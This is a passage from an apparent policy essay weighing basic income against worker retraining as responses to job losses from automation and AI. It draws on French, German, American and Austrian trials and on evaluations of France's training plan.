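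The American study was large enough to detect an effect on work. In the first results, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues published in July 2024, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. In a later version of the paper, the fall in participation was 3.9 points. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve. Stress and mental distress fell considerably in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

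A cut of 1.3 hours a week is about eight working days a year. Most people who work that much less will still have the routine, colleagues and status that Jahoda described. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues analysed survey data on about 70,000 people in Britain and found that eight hours of paid work a week was enough to bring most of the mental health benefit of having a job. The few people who stopped working altogether better illustrate what Bouzou fears, but mental health among the recipients as a whole ended up no worse than in the comparison group.

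### Would a permanent payment be different?

Some supporters and opponents of basic income distrust short trials. De Foucauld thinks people would probably go on doing useful things for a while, because they grew up in a society that expects them to work. He fears what would happen once a generation had grown up with a right to live without being useful to others. The political scientist Yannick Vanderborght, who supports basic income, says a temporary experiment on a small sample bears little relation to a real basic income in a real labour market.

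A three-year payment could understate the effect a lifetime income would have on work, since few people will give up a career for money that will soon stop. It could also overstate the effect, because someone who wants to take six months off or go back to college has a reason to do it while the payment lasts, whereas a person with a lifetime income could wait.

The trials also left out the higher taxes that most workers would pay on each extra euro they earned under a national scheme, since donors and governments provided the money. A few thousand recipients scattered across a country could not change what employers offer, either. If everybody could afford to refuse unpleasant jobs, employers might have to raise wages or improve conditions for those jobs, and they might pay less for pleasant jobs that people would still accept.

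Economists can model the taxes, but they have to assume people will respond as they did to much smaller reforms. In *Surfer plutôt que travailler ?*, Vanderborght cites a 2015 estimate by the Dutch government's economic forecasters that a basic income of 687 euros a month would reduce the supply of labour by 5.3 per cent. He accepts that nearly all the experiments and models, including the American and Canadian trials of a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980, point to some reduction.

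Alaska has the closest thing to a permanent, universal payment in a rich economy. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, children included, a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with employment in a weighted mix of similar states. They found that the dividend had no overall effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The result suggests that a payment can be permanent and universal without drawing people out of work. However, the dividend is far too small to live on, and the state funds it from oil revenue.

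#### The freedom to refuse a job and the freedom to take one

Vanderborght replies to de Foucauld and to the general charge that basic income rewards idleness, but not to Bouzou. He argues that an unconditional payment gives people two freedoms, which have opposite effects on how much they work. They can turn down jobs that are degrading, badly paid or offer no prospects, because the payment carries no duty to work. They can also accept jobs they could not otherwise afford to take, such as a part-time post that teaches them a trade, because they keep the payment when they earn. Philippe Van Parijs, with whom he has written a book on basic income, also stresses the link with training. Vanderborght says that nobody can predict the net effect.

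The American results weaken this argument, since recipients did not end up in better jobs after three years of extra money. The German results are more supportive, because recipients changed jobs more often. Vanderborght also thinks that most people would remain active, because they want to be useful and earn others' esteem. His reply is awkward for Bouzou, because if work is as rewarding as Bouzou hopes, people should need little pressure to keep doing it, and those who leave will mostly be leaving jobs unlike the ones in his closing passage.

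Vanderborght goes further and argues that the state should not favour work as a way of life. He sees the work ethic as one idea of a good life among several, and thinks a person who prefers to live frugally and surf is entitled to a fair share of what everybody has inherited, such as natural resources and past technical progress. De Foucauld answers that social ties depend on giving something back, so a permanent right to receive would damage them. No trial of basic income could settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe each other.

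How many people would leave work also depends on the amount. According to the OFCE, the philosopher André Gorz and the economist Baptiste Mylondo called for a payment high enough to let people choose not to work. Vanderborght would start with a modest sum, partly because its effects are uncertain. France's official poverty line was about 1,104 euros a month for a single person in 2017, so few people could have given up their jobs to live on the LIBER's 450 euros or Hamon's 600. Bouzou's worry about the loss of work applies much better to a payment of 1,100 euros or more, and no trial in a rich country has yet promised people that much for life.

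## Would training and transition support be enough?

Instead of a basic income, Bouzou would make it easier for companies to create jobs and train people to fill them. He supported Macron's labour reform and called for a very large effort in vocational training, because he saw "no point in allowing companies to create jobs" that people were unable to do.

Macron signed the reform into law on 22 September 2017. It capped the damages a court could award for unfair dismissal, at 20 months' pay for the longest-serving employees, and gave companies more freedom to negotiate their own rules with staff. Employers who know what a dismissal could cost should be more willing to hire. But the cap also makes dismissal cheaper, so it could either raise or lower the number of jobs. Unemployment fell from over 9 per cent in 2017 to just over 7 per cent in 2023, but the government also cut payroll taxes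 and subsidised apprenticeships over the same period, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the labour reform.

A report by the Assemblée nationale presented the 2018 training law as a continuation of the labour reform, with a personal training account, the CPF, at its centre.

Bouzou gives few details of the training he wants. He was most specific in a 2019 interview with the French bank Societe Generale, *Promoting youth integration must be a priority*. He said schools should provide a solid base in French, foreign languages, mathematics and general culture, and companies should then train young people for a particular job. He praised apprenticeships and the state-funded workshops that some countries run for school dropouts. From this we can tell roughly who would pay to train a 19-year-old. Apprentices also earn a wage while they learn, so covering their living costs is hardly a problem.

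Bouzou offers much less to a 45-year-old who has lost her job to a machine. He is not known to have said how long her retraining should last, who should pay for it or what income she should have meanwhile. Jutzet wants to help people through temporary technological unemployment and dismisses a robot tax as simplistic, but he describes no training plan from the book either. Bouzou may have taken French unemployment insurance for granted.

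### From a lost job to a new one

Suppose a claims clerk earns 2,000 euros a month before tax and loses her job when her insurance company automates claims. Local hospitals are short of nursing assistants, so she takes the training course, which lasts about eleven months in France, and a hospital hires her. For this to work, the vacancy must still exist when she finishes, she must be able to learn the job, and she must have enough to live on while she trains.

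Retraining can only fix unemployment caused by people lacking the skills for available jobs. Frick, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Quelles transitions professionnelles les demandeurs d'emploi effectuent-ils après une formation ?*, estimate that mismatch between occupations could explain up to 15 per cent of French unemployment. With unemployment at 7.5 per cent, that is at most about 1.1 percentage points. AI could increase the mismatch by removing jobs in some occupations while others stay short of staff, which would increase the amount of unemployment that training could address.

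Employers must also take the new qualification seriously, and some evidence suggests that they do. Insee's *Plan d'investissement dans les compétences* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications for hard-to-fill jobs. Applicants who had changed career after a long, certified course were about as likely to get an interview as those with a relevant diploma and experience.

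The clerk could probably afford to wait. Under the rules in force in 2025, unemployment insurance would pay her about 1,200 euros a month for up to 18 months if she was under 55. A 23-year-old translator who has never had a steady job would have no such insurance and usually no right to the RSA, which generally starts at 25. He could get a smaller allowance if he joined an intensive job-search programme. Yet since ChatGPT's launch, permanent hiring in France has fallen most steeply among people in their twenties in occupations exposed to AI.

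### What France's training plan achieved

France tried something close to Bouzou's "very large effort". The *Plan d'investissement dans les compétences* (PIC), a national plan to train jobseekers, ran from 2018 to 2023 and spent 12.1 of the 16.2 billion euros set aside for it. An independent scientific committee followed the plan throughout. Its final report, *Rapport final du comité scientifique de l'évaluation du Plan d'investissement* (Arbeláez Ayala, Bucher and colleagues, 2025), compared people who took a course leading to a qualification with similar jobseekers who took none.

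Two years after starting, 45 per cent of the trainees were in work, 8 percentage points more than in the comparison group. 67 per cent had found a job at some point in those two years, 9 points more than in the comparison group. The advantage took several months to appear, because people on a course have less time to look for work. Trainees who had a job at the two-year mark earned no more than people who had not trained.

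Even the 8 points are probably an overestimate. The committee could adjust for age or education but not for motivation, and motivated people are more likely both to sign up for a course and to find work without one. The gain in finding a job also varied by age. It was 16 points for older jobseekers and 3 for young ones, which suggests that training would help the 45-year-old clerk more than the young translator.

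Training helped jobseekers who were already fairly employable to change occupations, which directly supports Bouzou. Most of their gain came from jobs outside their previous occupation. Training was less good at steering people into the occupations that most needed staff. Of those who took a qualifying course, 39 per cent were working in a hard-to-fill occupation two years later, and the figure rose only to 46 per cent when the course had prepared them for one. Some of these jobs have poor pay and conditions, and better courses won't make people want them.

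The plan also increased training by less than its budget suggests. Jobseekers started 801,000 courses in 2017 and nearly 1.4 million in 2023, but much of the growth came from courses that people booked through their CPF accounts. These were mostly short, and the plan did not fund them. Without them, the total rose by 24 per cent to 996,000. According to France compétences (2026), the national training agency, the number of courses jobseekers started fell from 1.349 million in 2022 to 1.139 million in 2024, as the government cut the plan's funding.

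Apprenticeships, which Bouzou likes best, grew much faster, from about 300,000 new contracts in 2017 to more than 850,000 in 2023. The state paid employers thousands of euros for each apprentice. Most of the growth was among students in higher education, many of whom would have found work anyway.

#### Randomised trials and the problem of scale

Trials that offer training at random avoid the problem of motivation. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company, combines 56 such US trials. For every 100 people offered a place, two or three more ended up in work. Average earnings rose by about $1,000 a year, and each place cost about $13,000. Since governments recover more than half the money through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, the programmes roughly break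 even. They are worth running, but their effects are too small to make many people feel safe about losing their job.

A few programmes do several times better. They work with employers in an industry that needs staff and place people directly into jobs there. But attempts to copy them have often failed, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

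Helping some jobseekers can hurt others. Bruno Crépon and colleagues showed this in a French experiment that offered educated young jobseekers intensive job-search help and varied the share who received it from one area to another. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where work was scarce. Training avoids this problem if it fills vacancies nobody else could fill, but not if it prepares 200 people for 100 vacancies.

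### Can people retrain out of jobs exposed to AI?

American researchers have begun to study this using records from the main federal programme for jobseekers, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who trained with similar people who only received help looking for a job. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks are among the most common exposed occupations (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the comparison group. Those who aimed for another job with a lot of AI-exposed work gained 29 per cent less than those who trained for something more general.

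In a revision of the paper with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute most of it to people moving into less exposed occupations. For the claims clerk, that suggests a course in nursing may pay better than a course in using AI to process claims.

A gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly $6,000 a year, about six times what the randomised trials found. The original study included only people with earnings in every quarter before and after the programme, so it left out anyone who trained and then failed to find work. It also followed people for only nine months afterwards, and the gains came mainly from years when employers were short of staff. The randomised trials are a safer guide to what a displaced worker can expect.

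Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same federal programme. They analysed 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that 45 per cent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation. Few moved into less routine work, the kind that earlier automation threatened least. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Hyman and colleagues measured outcomes for people who received training, while only about 5 per cent of the participants Jacobs and Canedy studied received any. Training may help those who get it even if the programme moves few participants into less routine work.

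Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data, which supports Bouzou's preference for training inside companies. But apprenticeships depend on firms wanting beginners, so if AI leads firms to hire fewer junior staff, they will probably offer fewer apprenticeships in those jobs too.

### Does basic income compete with training?

Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher who has promoted basic income since 1982, thinks people need both training and a basic income. In Le Monde's interview *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (June 2026), he argues that a basic income would let people work fewer hours or take a break to retrain before their job disappears. He accepts that without training, the payment could become a way to keep people fed and quiet once the economy has no use for them.

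He now says that nobody seems to believe growth will make up for the jobs lost to automation and AI. This is an exaggeration, since half the economists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey expected no net change in jobs. But his support for a basic income does not depend on the claim. In The Progressive Post's *Il faut restructurer la manière dont on distribue les revenus* (2018), he wanted a basic income even though he was far from convinced that technology would make jobs disappear.

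The French evaluation supports him on one point. Many people in preparatory courses, which teach basic skills and help them choose a trade, needed money too urgently to continue. Only 14 per cent went on to a qualifying course within a year. When the authorities raised trainees' pay, more people signed up. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* likewise treats savings as one factor in how well someone can cope with losing a job, along with age, transferable skills and the local job market.

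Whether a basic income would provide enough money depends on its size, and Van Parijs names no amount. Under the LIBER, someone earning 2,000 euros a month would receive 450 and pay 460 in tax, leaving 1,990. If she dropped to four days a week to study and earned 1,600, she would have 1,682, which is 308 euros a month less. If she stopped work for a full-time course, she would have 450 euros, far less than the claims clerk's unemployment insurance. A small basic income would do little for her unless she could also draw other benefits. It would do more for the young translator, who has no unemployment insurance.

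Basic income and training compete for public money, but basic income would need far more of it. The PIC cost about 2 billion euros a year, against 30 to 49 billion for Hamon's narrowed plan. Cancelling the training would therefore barely help to fund the basic income, though even a small part of the basic income budget could transform training. Thirty billion euros would pay 2.3 million people 1,100 euros a month for a year of study. Bouzou could reasonably argue that this is a better use of the money if the aim is to get people into new jobs.

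If a payment is tied to a course, officials must decide which courses qualify, and they are not especially good at predicting which skills employers will want. People with jobs may not qualify until they have lost them, which is too late for the early change of direction that Van Parijs has in mind. An unconditional payment lets workers decide what training to take, or whether to train at all.

Van Parijs would tax capital more heavily to pay for both, but he sees a serious obstacle. Capital moves easily between countries, and the technology companies whose value is soaring are mostly American. Americans might receive some of that wealth through taxes or company shares, but people elsewhere would have no claim on it. A large French training programme would face the same difficulty if wages brought in less tax. If Bouzou is right that work will continue, both will be easier to fund.

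### Opponents of basic income who want a different remedy

Many people on the left also reject basic income because they value work, and few of them want Bouzou's labour reform. The economist Jean-Marie Harribey, a former co-president of the campaign group Attac France, fears a society divided between those with jobs and those without, as Kyrou and Moulier Boutang report. He would share out the work by shortening everyone's hours. France tried this when it cut the standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000. Official estimates credited the change with about 350,000 jobs, but the government cut employers' payroll taxes at the same time, and economists still dispute how many of the jobs came from the shorter week. (Hamon wanted shorter hours as well as a basic income, so the two are compatible.)

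Others want a right to a job. *Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée* (TZCLD), a movement against long-term unemployment, sets up non-profit companies that offer local people who have long been out of work permanent contracts at the minimum wage. Employees choose their own hours and do useful work that existing firms do not provide. The scheme started in ten areas under a 2016 law. A paper on the website of TZCLD (2021) objects that an unconditional income would tempt young people to neglect their studies and put off looking for work. Bouzou might well agree, but he relies on companies to create jobs and wants people trained to fill them, whereas the movement creates jobs to suit the people who need them.

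A job guarantee trial in Marienthal, the village that Jahoda studied, has produced promising evidence. From 2020 the regional employment service offered a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned participants to start earlier or later and compared the two groups. Those already in the scheme had more financial security, more structure to their days and more social contact. The trial involved only a few dozen people in one small place, so its results don't show whether a government could find useful work for hundreds of thousands.

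Philippe Poutou, a car worker who ran for president in 2017 for the New Anticapitalist Party, thought the liberal version of basic income would destroy social protection and make jobs more precarious. He wanted a minimum wage of 1,700 euros a month after deductions, and the same minimum income for people who were unemployed, ill, retired or in training. This would be very expensive, but Poutou at least specified what people would live on while they retrain, which Bouzou does not.

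Harribey, TZCLD and Poutou could all accept that work matters and that robots will not end it, and still reject Bouzou's programme. To answer them, he would need to show that companies will create enough decent jobs once hiring is easier, and that training can get people into those jobs at a lower cost than shorter hours or guaranteed employment. The French evaluation showed a modest gain in employment and none in pay.
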